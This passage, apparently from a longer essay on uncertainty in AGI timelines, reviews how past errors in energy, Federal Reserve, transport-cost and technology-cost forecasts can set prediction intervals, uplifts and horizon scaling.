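| Centred past errors | Reference case | 4 | 4 |
| Normal curve from past changes in the quantity | Reference case | 3 | 8 |
| Raw past errors (the 1971 recipe) | Reference case moved by the median past error | 2 | 1 |

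The normal curve based on past errors beat the scenarios for all 18 quantities, each time with 95% confidence. The shape of the distribution mattered little, since for 13 of the quantities the best method's score was less than 5% better than the second-best's. This helps when there are few past forecasts, because a standard deviation is easier to estimate from a few errors than the tails are.

The centre of the interval mattered much more. Centred errors beat the scenarios with 95% confidence for 17 quantities and with 92% confidence for the remaining one. Raw errors, which differ only by also correcting for past bias, did so for six. Kaack and colleagues also tested the point forecasts alone, and found that shifting the reference case by its median past error made it less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities. The exceptions were coal production and residential energy use, the two quantities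 for which the 1971 recipe scored best.

Correcting for past bias can make forecasts worse if the bias changes direction. The EIA's coal price forecasts were too high for a long period and then too low, so a correction learned from the first period would have lowered forecasts that needed raising. Centring the errors gave the best score for coal prices. The EIA also badly underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s, but growth later fell close to zero, so a correction learned from the 1990s alone would have made the later forecasts too high. Over the test period, the best forecast was that sales would stay at their latest value.

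### How much the energy results prove

The scenarios were an easy benchmark to beat because the EIA doesn't offer them as intervals with a stated coverage, and changing one assumption at a time gives a narrow range. Kaack and colleagues therefore also tested a more generous reading of the scenarios, a normal curve with the farther of the two extreme scenarios one standard deviation from the centre. The best empirical method still beat this curve with 95% confidence for every quantity except petroleum consumption, where the confidence was 74%.

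These confidence levels are probably too high. The test used between 5 and 11 outcomes at each horizon and treated them as independent, but errors at long horizons were strongly correlated from one outlook to the next. The 18 quantities aren't independent either, since some are the same price in different dollars and electricity prices tend to follow coal prices. The result for bias is harder to dismiss as chance because it was so one-sided, but it comes from one agency and little more than a decade of outcomes.

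The scores also only compare the methods with each other, so they show that past errors gave a better distribution than the scenarios did, but not that an 80% interval contained 80% of outcomes. The record of forecast errors may not have been essential either, since the method that used only past changes in each quantity often did nearly as well. A forecaster could therefore get a reasonable interval width without past forecasts for something with a long history, like oil prices, but not for an event that has never happened.

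The EIA's models, energy markets and regulations had all changed over the years, so the errors were unlikely to be stationary. Kaack and colleagues tried giving more weight to the past errors that seemed most relevant, but this improved on the 1971 method only in some cases. They suspected that weighting would work better with more data.

Economists have also used the method for crop prices. In 2011, Isengildina-Massa and colleagues published empirical intervals for the US Department of Agriculture's commodity price forecasts. This work is cited as an example of established practice by Kaack and colleagues, who also mention the "cone of uncertainty" that American forecasters draw around the predicted track of a hurricane. Errors in price forecasts tend to be lopsided, so the logarithmic scale is probably sensible for crops as well as for oil and gas.

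### The Federal Reserve's error bands

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes its participants' economic forecasts four times a year. In late 2007 it began publishing the typical size of past forecast errors alongside these forecasts. In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain how the committee calculates these figures and how well they describe the forecasting record.

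For each quantity and horizon, the committee uses the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of the past 20 years of forecasts. The band extends this far above and below the median forecast. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the band should contain 68% of outcomes, which Reifschneider and Tulip round to 70%. At horizons of three years or more, the typical error was about 2 percentage points for growth and unemployment, 1 point for inflation and 2¾ points for short-term interest rates. A forecast of 5% unemployment at those horizons therefore has a band from 3% to 7%.

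Errors this large mean that the longer forecasts had little or no predictive power. Between 1996 and 2015, the standard deviation was 1.0 percentage points for inflation and 1.8 for unemployment, so the forecasts missed by about as much as the outcomes varied. The finance chiefs' stock market forecasts had the same weakness, but a band around such forecasts can still have the right width.

The committee's own record is too short for its longer forecasts, and the committee has changed the measure of inflation it forecasts several times. So it uses the past errors of five other sources: the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of private forecasters. Reifschneider and Tulip checked whether this was reasonable and found that typical errors usually differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points from one forecaster to another.

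Borrowing provides errors at longer horizons, but it adds little independent evidence. The correlation between different forecasters' errors was typically 0.85 to 0.98, because they had much the same information and were surprised by the same shocks. If six forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their average bias is about as informative as that of 1.1 independent forecasters. A large group of forecasters who share the same assumptions can therefore seem to provide more evidence than it does.

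Some central banks use similar data differently. The Reserve Bank of Australia, for example, uses quantiles of the past errors. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, 20 errors give a 70% interval that runs from the 4th to the 17th in order of size. That range contains 14 of the 20 past errors. But if the errors are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 gaps between, below and above them, and the range spans only 13 of those gaps, so its expected coverage is 62%. The interval would have to run from the 3rd error to the 18th to cover at least 70%.

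The European Central Bank leaves errors larger than two standard deviations out of its calculation. Suppose 20 past errors have a root mean square of 1 point, and a new error of 4 points replaces a typical one. The Federal Reserve's method would widen the band by about a third, to 1.3 points on either side. The European rule could exclude the new error and leave the band unchanged. Excluding large errors gives a fair picture of ordinary years, but it removes the evidence that matters most for judging the chance of extreme outcomes.

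### How stable the spread was

The size of economic forecast errors has changed considerably over time. In an earlier study that Reifschneider and Tulip cite, Tulip found that the Federal Reserve staff's errors for growth were about 40% smaller after 1984 than before. Their errors for one measure of inflation fell by between a half and two-thirds. If the errors were normally distributed, a 68% band based on the earlier growth errors would have contained about 90% of the later outcomes, and one based on the earlier inflation errors would have contained 95% or more.

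The errors then grew again. Reifschneider and Tulip compared errors from 1988 to 2007 with those from 1996 to 2015, a period that includes the financial crisis. Typical errors for growth, unemployment and interest rates were much larger in the later period, while those for inflation had barely changed. Bands based on the earlier, calmer period would have been too narrow for the years that followed. But if such crises happen less than once every 20 years, bands based on the later period are too wide.

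A 20-year window is a compromise between including rare events and leaving out conditions that no longer apply. The committee also asks participants to judge whether uncertainty is higher, lower or about the same as in the past 20 years. In every set of forecasts from October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority said that growth and unemployment were more uncertain than usual, and they were right as the crisis began. It may be easier to judge whether a given range is too narrow than to produce a good range from scratch.

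Policymakers have a weaker record when they judge whether outcomes are more likely to fall above or below their forecasts. Reifschneider and Tulip cite a study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld that casts doubt on the Bank of England's judgments of this kind.

It is harder to tell whether the bands contain the stated 70% of outcomes. Reifschneider and Tulip report the share of errors from 1996 to 2015 that fell within one root mean squared error, but they calculated that measure from the same years. The shares therefore test whether the errors are roughly normally distributed, not whether old errors predict new ones. The table gives the results for forecasts made 12 quarters ahead, all of which came from the White House. The last two columns follow from the published shares.

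| Quantity | Root mean squared error (points) | Mean error (points) | Inside the band | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.2 | −0.9 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Unemployment rate | 1.9 | +0.3 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Inflation | 1.0 | −0.2 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 2.4 | −1.5 | 55% | 0% | 45% |

With only 20 outcomes for each quantity, and errors that overlap in time, none of these shares differs significantly from 68%. Reifschneider and Tulip also checked the committee's own forecasts since late 2007 and found that about 72% of the errors for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation were within the bands. These shares are close to the 68% target, but the bands also appear to use errors from 1996 to 2015, a period that includes the crisis.

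### A bias that lasted

Reifschneider and Tulip found no persistent bias in forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. Growth averaged 0.9 points below the three-year forecasts, but this could be due to chance, because a single deep recession had a large effect on the 20-year average. They advise not shifting the forecasts, which is consistent with the results for energy.

Interest rates are the exception. Since the mid-1980s, forecasters had been predicting rates that were too high, and at most of the longer horizons this bias is unlikely to be due to chance. It arose partly because the economy's normal interest rate was falling, perhaps by 3 percentage points over 25 years, and forecasters recognized this only gradually. They may also have underestimated how far the Federal Reserve would cut rates in a downturn. For three decades, correcting interest rate forecasts for past bias would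 have moved them in the right direction.

For these forecasts, widening alone put probability in the wrong place. The root mean squared error combines bias and spread:

(root mean squared error)² = (mean error)² + (standard deviation)².

At 12 quarters, the root mean squared error was 2.4 points and the mean error was −1.5, which leaves a standard deviation of about 1.9. A band that extends 2.4 points on each side of the uncorrected forecast is therefore widened by the bias in both directions, although the bias was in only one. No outcome in the 20 years was above the band, and 45% were below it. Kaack and colleagues based the width of their normal curve on the standard deviation, which excludes the bias. With errors like these, their method would have given a narrower band around the same uncorrected forecast.

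Reifschneider and Tulip still advise against correcting the interest-rate forecasts, because forecasters should learn from their mistakes. This argument is weaker here than for growth, because the bias had already lasted three decades. But continuing to subtract 1.5 points from every forecast would also have been risky, because it assumed a further decline in rates. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until December 2015, and by September 2026 the rate had risen to between 3.75% and 4%, according to The Standard's *Fed policymakers forecast one more rate hike this year* (2026).

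Rates near zero cause another difficulty. They can go slightly negative, as some central banks have shown, but they can't fall by several points from there, so when the forecast is low, any large error has to be upward. The recorded errors were mostly downward, because for most of the 20 years rates were high enough to fall a long way. Reifschneider and Tulip consider cutting the band off at zero, but they worry that readers would think the committee regarded negative rates as unrealistic or undesirable. The logarithmic scale that suits energy prices doesn't work for a rate that can reach zero, but it does suit waiting times, which have to be positive.

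### Inflation since 2021

The high inflation of recent years tests error bands based on calmer periods. In September 2026 the committee's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that inflation had been above the 2% target for more than five years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). This doesn't show how often inflation fell outside the bands, which also depends on what the committee had forecast. The latest median forecast for 2027 is 2.3%, and with the one-point error of 1996 to 2015, its band would reach 3.3%. But if forecasters kept expecting a quick return to 2% during those five years, inflation would mostly have exceeded their forecasts, and when it fell outside symmetrical bands, it would mostly have been above them.

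If the committee still uses a 20-year window that moves forward each year, its 2026 figures cover 2006 to 2025, which includes the financial crisis and the recent inflation. By 2030, the errors for 2008 and 2009 will have dropped out, and the bands for growth and unemployment could narrow for that reason alone.

In early 2017 the committee said it intended to add charts showing the bands around its forecasts. The Federal Reserve (2026) still released tables and charts of the committee's projections after its meeting of 15–16 September, and The Standard reports that they included an index of policymakers' uncertainty about inflation. Only 18 of the 19 policymakers submitted interest-rate forecasts, and Warsh told reporters, "Those aren't my forecasts." The Federal Reserve is reviewing how it communicates, so the future of the projections is uncertain. Ending the projections would not by itself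 end the record of errors, because the longer-horizon figures already come entirely from other forecasters.

### What forecasts of AI lack

The energy and economic archives contain decades of forecasts of nearly the same quantities, which researchers can compare with measured outcomes, but they are barely large enough to estimate prediction intervals. The EIA's record to 2016 had 31 errors at the shortest horizons but only 19 at the longest that Kaack and colleagues analysed. Nineteen errors are just enough for a 90% interval with equal tails if the overlap between forecasts is ignored. When the test period began, there were only about a dozen errors for forecasts eight years ahead.

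Researchers also had to keep the forecasts comparable. Kaack and colleagues dropped industrial energy use because the EIA had changed its definition. Reifschneider and Tulip adjusted the growth figures because government statisticians had started counting software and other intangible investment, which earlier forecasters had not been trying to predict. People who forecast AGI don't share a definition, and like the Federal Reserve, they have to use errors from other forecasts. The Federal Reserve can justify this by showing that the other forecasters make errors of about the same size when they predict the same quantities, but nobody can yet make that comparison for forecasts of AGI.

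## Cost and schedule uplifts for large projects

A city builds a particular tram line only once, so nobody has a record of past errors in forecasting its cost. Planners can use the errors from similar projects instead. British transport planners have done this since 2004 with uplifts, which are percentages they add to an estimate so that the risk of exceeding it falls to a chosen level. Correcting for past bias made most of the energy forecasts worse, and Reifschneider and Tulip advised against it for economic forecasts. Uplifts are still mostly a correction for bias, because large projects run over budget far more often than under it.

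### The outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan a task think too much about its details, which is called the inside view, and too little about how similar tasks turned out, which is the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need another 18 to 30 months. When someone asked one of them, an expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage, he realized that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had made one of the optimistic guesses himself. The team finished eight years later, a time ratio of about three to five.

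The range of seven to ten years leaves out the teams that gave up. If 40% of teams never finish, half of all teams is five-sixths of those that do, so the time by which half of all teams have finished lies towards the slow end of the range.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. The forecaster then builds a probability distribution from the outcomes of those projects and decides where the new project belongs in it. Flyvbjerg explains that this moves the forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widens the stated interval towards the spread of the class.

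Kahneman's expert looked only at how long other teams had taken and ignored his own team's estimate. An uplift corrects the planner's estimate, using the ratio of actual to estimated cost in past projects. A planner can therefore put a £50 million road and a £500 million road in the same reference class if their estimates were wrong by similar percentages.

### Reading an uplift from past overruns

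The first official uplifts appeared in guidance that Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, wrote for the UK Department for Transport with the consultancy COWI. The data covered 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels in Europe and North America. For each project,

cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost,

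with both costs adjusted for inflation. The estimate is the one that decision makers had when they approved the project, or the nearest available one.

Sorting the overruns from lowest to highest gives the uplift for any level of risk. In the road data, 80% of projects had an overrun of 32% or less. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrun therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so £100 million becomes a budget of £132 million. The table applies the published uplifts to a £100 million road and a £300 million metro line.

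| Accepted risk of overrun | Road uplift | Road budget | Rail uplift | Metro budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115m | 40% | £420m |
| 40% | 24% | £124m | 45% | £435m |
| 30% | 27% | £127m | 51% | £453m |
| 20% | 32% | £132m | 57% | £471m |
| 10% | 45% | £145m | 68% | £504m |

The guidance mistakenly gives £504 million, the metro budget for a 10% risk, as the budget for a 20% risk.

The uplift for a 50% risk is the median overrun, so adding it only re-centres the estimate. Any further uplift is a margin for uncertainty. At a 20% risk, the metro line's uplift of 57 percentage points includes 40 for re-centring and 17 for margin. The road's uplift of 32 points includes 15 for re-centring and 17 for margin.

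The final step, placing the new project in the distribution, is the easiest to abuse, because every project team can find reasons to think its project is better than average. Flyvbjerg admits that this step relies partly on intuition, so it is open to the same optimism. He allows a smaller uplift only with firm evidence of better risk management, and he recommends reducing the uplift as the budget is spent, so that half the uplift remains when half the budget is gone.

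### The revision of 2020

The department later commissioned new figures from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that had taken over and expanded Flyvbjerg's database. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) used data on 977 road projects, 355 rail projects and 117 bridges and tunnels. It also added uplifts for schedules, which the 2004 guidance had left out for lack of data. It measured schedules from the approval of the final business case to the opening date.

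| Project type | Cost uplift, 2004 (50% / 20% risk) | Cost uplift, 2020 (50% / 20% risk) | Schedule uplift, 2020 (50% / 20% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% / 32% | 16% / 47% | 11% / 57% |
| Rail | 40% / 57% | 19% / 60% | 20% / 61% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% / 55% | 20% / 62% | 4% / 40% |
| Buildings | – | 13% / 84% | 5% / 68% |
| IT systems | – | 0% / 50% | 0% / 58% |

The median rail overrun fell by half, or 21 percentage points, between the two reports, although a change of definition should have raised it. Planners add the 2004 uplifts to a budget that already includes a standard contingency, but add the 2020 uplifts to a base cost without one. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, because Flyvbjerg puts the standard deviation of rail overruns at about 38 percentage points, which gives a median from 46 projects a standard error of roughly 7 points. The larger database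 presumably contains a different mix of rail projects.

The uplift also depends on the reference class. For British roads, the 2020 uplift for a 20% risk is 37%, compared with 47% for roads worldwide. Oxford Global Projects ran several statistical tests of whether British road costs differ from those elsewhere. Most found a difference, but the main one did not. The consultants recommended the British figures because the sample was large, at just over 200 projects. They consider fewer than 20 projects too few, which rules out separate British figures for rail.

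Estimates made before the final business case are less reliable. For rail at a 20% risk, the cost uplift is 121% at the strategic outline stage, 77% at the outline stage and 60% at the final business case. The median is 19% at all three stages. Oxford Global Projects reports as a new finding that early estimates have the same typical error but a longer tail of bad outcomes. It suggests that a minority of projects with major changes of scope may explain the longer tail.

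The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the tables. For roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings and rolling stock, the cost uplift for a 20% risk is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline stage than at the final stage, and exactly 44 points higher again at the strategic outline stage. Separate data for five kinds of project would be very unlikely to produce identical increases, so the consultants probably estimated one adjustment and added it to each type. The schedule uplifts for the same five types are also exactly 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the final stage.

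### Why uplifts go one way

In the 2020 data, about eight in ten road projects and seven in ten rail projects exceeded their estimated cost. Even the 40th percentile of rail overruns in the 2004 data was 33%. Most of a two-sided interval around a rail estimate would therefore lie above it. An uplift uses only the upper limit, because the people who set budgets want to know the risk of running out of money. The 2004 tables list no percentile below the 50th.

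The direction of the correction depends on what the planners are forecasting. Passenger numbers on new rail lines were on average 51% below the forecasts in Flyvbjerg's data, so an outside view lowers passenger forecasts. It moves completion dates later. A rail project that planners expect to take five years has an even chance of opening within six years and an 80% chance of opening within about eight. These figures come from projects that did open, so they leave out any that a government abandoned or was still building. A schedule uplift would move every date in an AGI timeline later, which would make sense only if AGI resembles a late project.

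For IT systems, the median overrun is zero for both cost and schedule. The 50% uplift for a 20% risk of overrun is therefore entirely a safety margin, and a planner would be wrong to use it to correct for typical optimism.

The energy forecasts were too high in some decades and too low in others, whereas Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts for transport projects had been too low for 70 years without improving. An incentive may explain the difference. Cities compete for national funds, and a city with an honest estimate can lose to one whose estimate is too low. The US Energy Information Administration has no comparable reason to underestimate the price of coal. It makes more sense to correct for a bias caused by a lasting incentive than for one caused by misreading a particular decade.

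### Did British budgets improve?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most optimistic evidence. It covers 39 British transport projects, each costing more than $100 million, that the government approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, whereas a 2002 study for the Treasury found an average of 38%.

A before-and-after comparison like this can show that budgets became closer to actual costs, but it can show that uplifts were the reason only if the two groups of projects were otherwise alike and nothing else changed. Here the groups were quite different. The older figure comes from 50 large public projects of various kinds, while 35 of the 39 newer projects were roads, which have smaller overruns than other transport projects. Flyvbjerg also points out that the Treasury's study often measured overruns from an earlier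 and less reliable estimate. Park could do little about these differences because the British government had not kept records of the older projects.

The 5% is also an overrun against budgets that already included the uplift. Suppose that road estimates were exactly as bad after 2003 as before. Roads in Flyvbjerg's database overran by 20.4% on average. Adding 15% to every estimate would have reduced that to

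1.204 ÷ 1.15 − 1 = 4.7%.

Park found 4.7% for the 35 roads. The match is partly luck, since the standard error of an average from so few projects is nearly 7 percentage points. But we would expect a match if planners kept underestimating as before and the uplift made up for it.

Re-centring seems to have worked about as intended, but individual forecasts stayed very uncertain. Outcomes in Park's sample ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Average overrun is also a poor measure of accuracy, because doubling every budget would reduce it further. The score that Kaack and colleagues used for energy forecasts would penalize budgets that were too large.

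The British budgets were meant to be sufficient for half of projects, and 62% of the 39 projects stayed within them. If the true rate were 50%, a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the budgets may have been right or slightly too generous.

Park also looked at 68 American transport projects from the same years, whose budgets came from computer simulations of each project's risks, without a reference class. The budgets were meant to be enough 70% of the time but were enough only 53% of the time, which makes it less likely that forecasting had improved everywhere. Park then compared average overruns as if the British budgets had also been set at the 70% level. The British average was significantly lower than the American one for all projects together, but for roads alone the difference could have been due to chance.

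Both samples leave out projects that governments cancelled or had not finished by 2019. Among projects approved in 2014, for example, the quick ones would be complete, but some of the slow ones would still be under construction. If slow projects also tend to be expensive, the true overruns in both countries were larger than the samples show.

### The Edinburgh tram and other tests

The first project to use the uplifts was Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram, in October 2004. According to Flyvbjerg, the promoter, a city-owned company, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the figures for the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, which gave £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. Fewer than 40% of past rail projects had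 kept their overruns to 25% or less, so on these figures the chance of staying within £320 million was under 40%.

Ove Arup thought that even £400 million might be too low, because Line 2 had not yet reached an outline business case, the stage the uplifts were meant for. If the 2020 uplift for a strategic outline had been available, the budget for a 20% risk would have been £564 million. A planner could therefore have defended any budget from £400 million to £564 million at the same level of risk, depending on which table seemed to apply. The tram's final cost could not have shown which budget was right, because one project in five should exceed a budget with a 20% risk, so an uplift can only be tested on many projects.

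The main evidence against the method in practice is Tim Themsen's long-term study of a Danish public megaproject that cost several billion kroner. According to Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, Themsen found that the method did not make the cost estimates more accurate. His explanation was that estimates come out of negotiations among people who each want a particular answer and who also decide how to apply the correction. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show a way for uplifts to fail that statistics on past overruns would not reveal.

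Promoters can deliberately cancel out an uplift by lowering their estimates. If a promoter believes that a road will win approval only at £100 million and knows that officials will add 32%, they can submit an estimate of about £76 million. Later overruns would then be larger, officials would have to raise the uplift, and promoters could lower their estimates again. Park's results show no sign that this happened on a large scale with British roads, since lowering the estimates would have brought back the old overruns.

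Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and concluded that the results were generally positive but came mostly from small or narrow studies. One of the larger tests used 420 completed buildings in Turkey. According to Oxford Global Projects, the researchers calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and tested them on the rest. The uplifts improved forecasts most at the early stages, but methods such as regression did better once the design was finished. Tests like this use projects that had no uplift applied at the time, so they can't show whether planners would have changed their estimates in response to one.

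One study found no pressing need for the method in Iceland, where road estimates were already fairly accurate. Another, of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, found that uplifts would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and on balance would not have improved the economic results. An uplift that is right on average can still lead to bad decisions, because it raises the expected cost of well-run and badly run projects by the same percentage.

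### Baselines, samples and causes

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the research behind the uplifts as "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in the same journal with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The tone was bad on both sides, but some of the disagreement affects how much anyone should trust an uplift.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure overruns from the budget when the contract is signed, rather than when the decision to build is made. Suppose a government approves a bridge at £100 million, signs a contract for £120 million and ends up paying £130 million. The overrun is 30% from the decision and about 8% from the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the later baseline is right for judging contractors, but that the earlier one shows whether the people who approved the bridge knew what it would cost. Flyvbjerg and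 colleagues are right about uplifts, as long as planners apply each uplift to an estimate from the same project stage as the baseline used to measure the overruns.

The critics also say that the original sample of 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general, and calculate that a proper sample would have needed 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they had acknowledged in 2002 that the sample was unrepresentative. They had included every project with usable data, and they expect this to understate overruns, because managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their figures. They also say, correctly, that the necessary sample size hardly depends on how many projects exist. But they then argue that any sample is large enough if its results are statistically significant. A sample large enough to show that the average overrun is above zero can still be much too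 small to locate the 90th percentile.

The dispute over what causes overruns is the hardest to resolve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues hold that the root cause is human bias, including both honest optimism and deliberate understatement. Ordinary mistakes should average out near zero and shrink as data and models improve, and Flyvbjerg's main evidence is that overruns have done neither. Love and other critics put more weight on complexity, scope changes and plain error, and note that some estimators are too pessimistic.

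Flyvbjerg's evidence doesn't quite rule out honest error. Costs have a long tail on the high side, because a project can easily cost twice its estimate but can't cost less than zero. An engineer who correctly forecasts the most likely cost will therefore be too low on average, even without bias. IT systems have a median overrun of zero and an average overrun of 42%, which looks more like a long tail than widespread optimism. This explanation is less convincing for roads and rail, where the typical overrun has been well above zero.

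Chantal Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply with thirteen others, yet the review she led in 2025 calls the science of causes "far from settled". Planners can use an uplift without knowing the cause, as long as the cause persists, but they need to know it to predict how people will react to the uplift. Promoters who understate costs on purpose have a reason to offset an uplift with even lower estimates, while honest forecasters do not. Flyvbjerg therefore expects uplifts to achieve little in highly political projects unless independent reviewers check the estimates and forecasters face penalties for misleading ones. Kahneman told Park that the method should work against deliberate understatement too, but he assumed that an independent agency would check the estimates.

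### Fat tails and small samples

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are much more common than on a normal curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say cost overruns are generally fat-tailed, and the 2020 figures for IT systems support this. Half of the 5,303 projects had no overrun, and 80% had an overrun of 50% or less. The average overrun was 42%, excluding the best and worst 5% of projects. For the average to be that high, projects between the 80th and 95th percentiles must have overrun by at least 150% on average. The 20%-risk uplift of 50% does not reflect the size of these overruns.

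High percentiles estimated from small samples tend to be too low, even without fat tails. The 2004 guidance suggests that ten past projects will normally be enough. With ten projects, a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget might use the eighth-smallest overrun as the uplift. But if the new project is exchangeable with the past ones, its overrun is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven gaps around the past overruns. Only eight of those gaps lie below the eighth-smallest overrun, so the chance of staying within budget is 73%. With 20 projects it is 76%, and with the 172 roads the difference from 80% is negligible.

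A fat tail makes such a shortfall much larger. The 2004 guidance drew on 34 bridges and tunnels. In a sample of that size, there is an even chance that no project reaches the true 98th percentile, so the largest overrun in the sample is typically near that percentile. A planner who wants only a 1% risk of exceeding the budget might use the largest overrun as the 99th percentile. If overruns followed a normal curve centred on zero, the 99th percentile would be about 13% larger than the 98th, and the planner would be only slightly short. If the tail were fat enough that doubling the size of an overrun only cut the chance of exceeding it to a third, the 99th percentile would be about 55% larger than the 98th.

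The planner usually can't tell which case applies, because the evidence would be in the part of the tail that the sample missed. In 71% of samples of 34 projects, no project reaches the true 99th percentile. When a sample does contain a disaster, the uplift looks absurdly high, and planners may be tempted to remove the disaster as an outlier. If, as Flyvbjerg suspects, the worst projects are the least likely to release their figures, samples of any size will tend to understate the tail.

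The 2004 guidance recommends the 50%-risk uplift to a government that funds many projects, on the grounds that savings on some will pay for overruns on others. That uplift is the median overrun, so this works only if the median and the average are the same. In the 2020 data, the median overrun for rail is 19% and the average is 30%. A government that funded 100 rail projects with estimates of £10 million each would set aside £1.19 billion but should expect to spend about £1.3 billion.

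Oxford Global Projects recommends using the average for economic appraisals, again leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end, because the full average would lead to very large uplifts. Leaving out the extreme cases is reasonable if they are data errors. But if they are real, a government will have to pay for them, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves list removing outliers as bad practice.

Adding enough money to cover the tail is rarely practical, because few funders would approve a budget of three or four times the estimate. Flyvbjerg and a co-author, Dan Gardner, have since recommended finding the most likely causes of extreme overruns and preventing them, which they call cutting off the tail. Cantarelli and colleagues object that nobody knows how much a given amount of prevention should reduce the uplift. Researchers can't learn this from past overruns unless they also record what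 each project did to prevent them.

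## Long-range technology forecasts and how errors grow with the horizon

Few scorable forecasts look twenty years ahead, and most forecasts with known outcomes looked only one to three years ahead. An AGI timeline covers decades, so correcting it requires a rule for scaling up errors from shorter horizons. Technology costs are a good place to look for such a rule, because researchers can take a long series of past costs, forecast from every year in it and compare the errors at each horizon.

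### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived and tested a rule of this kind. They started from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The percentage differs greatly between technologies. It was about 10% for solar panels and nearly 40% for transistors.

Real costs don't fall smoothly, so Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

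log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock.

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

To forecast *h* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends that trend from the latest cost. The error then has two parts:

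error = *h* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next *h* shocks.

If the shocks are independent, their sum has a variance of *K*² × *h*, so its typical size grows with the square root of the horizon. The estimated drift is an average of *m* noisy changes, which gives it a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by *h*. Adding the two parts gives

error variance = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*).

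With ten years of data, the variance of the forecast error is 1.1 *K*² at one year and 20 *K*² at ten. The typical error at ten years is therefore about 4.3 times the error at one year. A square-root rule, which ignores error in the estimated trend, gives a ratio of 3.2.

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At longer horizons, the error in the estimated trend dominates, and forecast errors grow almost in proportion to the horizon. In a twenty-year forecast based on five years of data, trend error accounts for 80% of the error variance.

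### Shocks that carry over

In the cost data, a good year tended to follow a good year. This may be partly an artefact, since many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes look related. Farmer and Lafond allow for it by letting a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the next year's change. If the forecaster still makes forecasts in the simple way, the formula becomes

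error variance = σ² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)],

where σ² is the variance of the new shocks. Setting θ to zero gives back the earlier formula. Farmer and Lafond's best-fitting value was 0.63. With ten years of data, that makes the typical ten-year error about 5.7 times the one-year error.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested both formulas by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They collected cost or price series for 66 technologies, including DNA sequencing, polystyrene, beer and milk, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Each forecast used the five latest yearly changes. They forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecast errors.

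Milk prices are much steadier than memory chip prices, so their raw forecast errors can't be pooled. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own recent volatility and by the growth factor from the formula. If the model is right, the rescaled errors from every technology and horizon follow the same Student *t* distribution. It looks like a normal curve with fatter tails, because the forecaster has only a few years of data to estimate volatility. With five yearly changes, having to estimate volatility doubles the expected squared error, measured in units of estimated volatility.

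The formula with independent shocks predicted average squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, so the typical errors it predicted were too small by a factor of about 1.4. With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the errors at almost every horizon, and the pooled errors fitted the predicted distribution well enough to pass a statistical test. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce this match, so the match in the overall size of the errors isn't independent evidence for the formula. The match in how the errors grow with the horizon is better evidence, because a single value of θ had to fit twenty horizons. When they estimated θ directly from the series, they got about 0.25, which the test rejected. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

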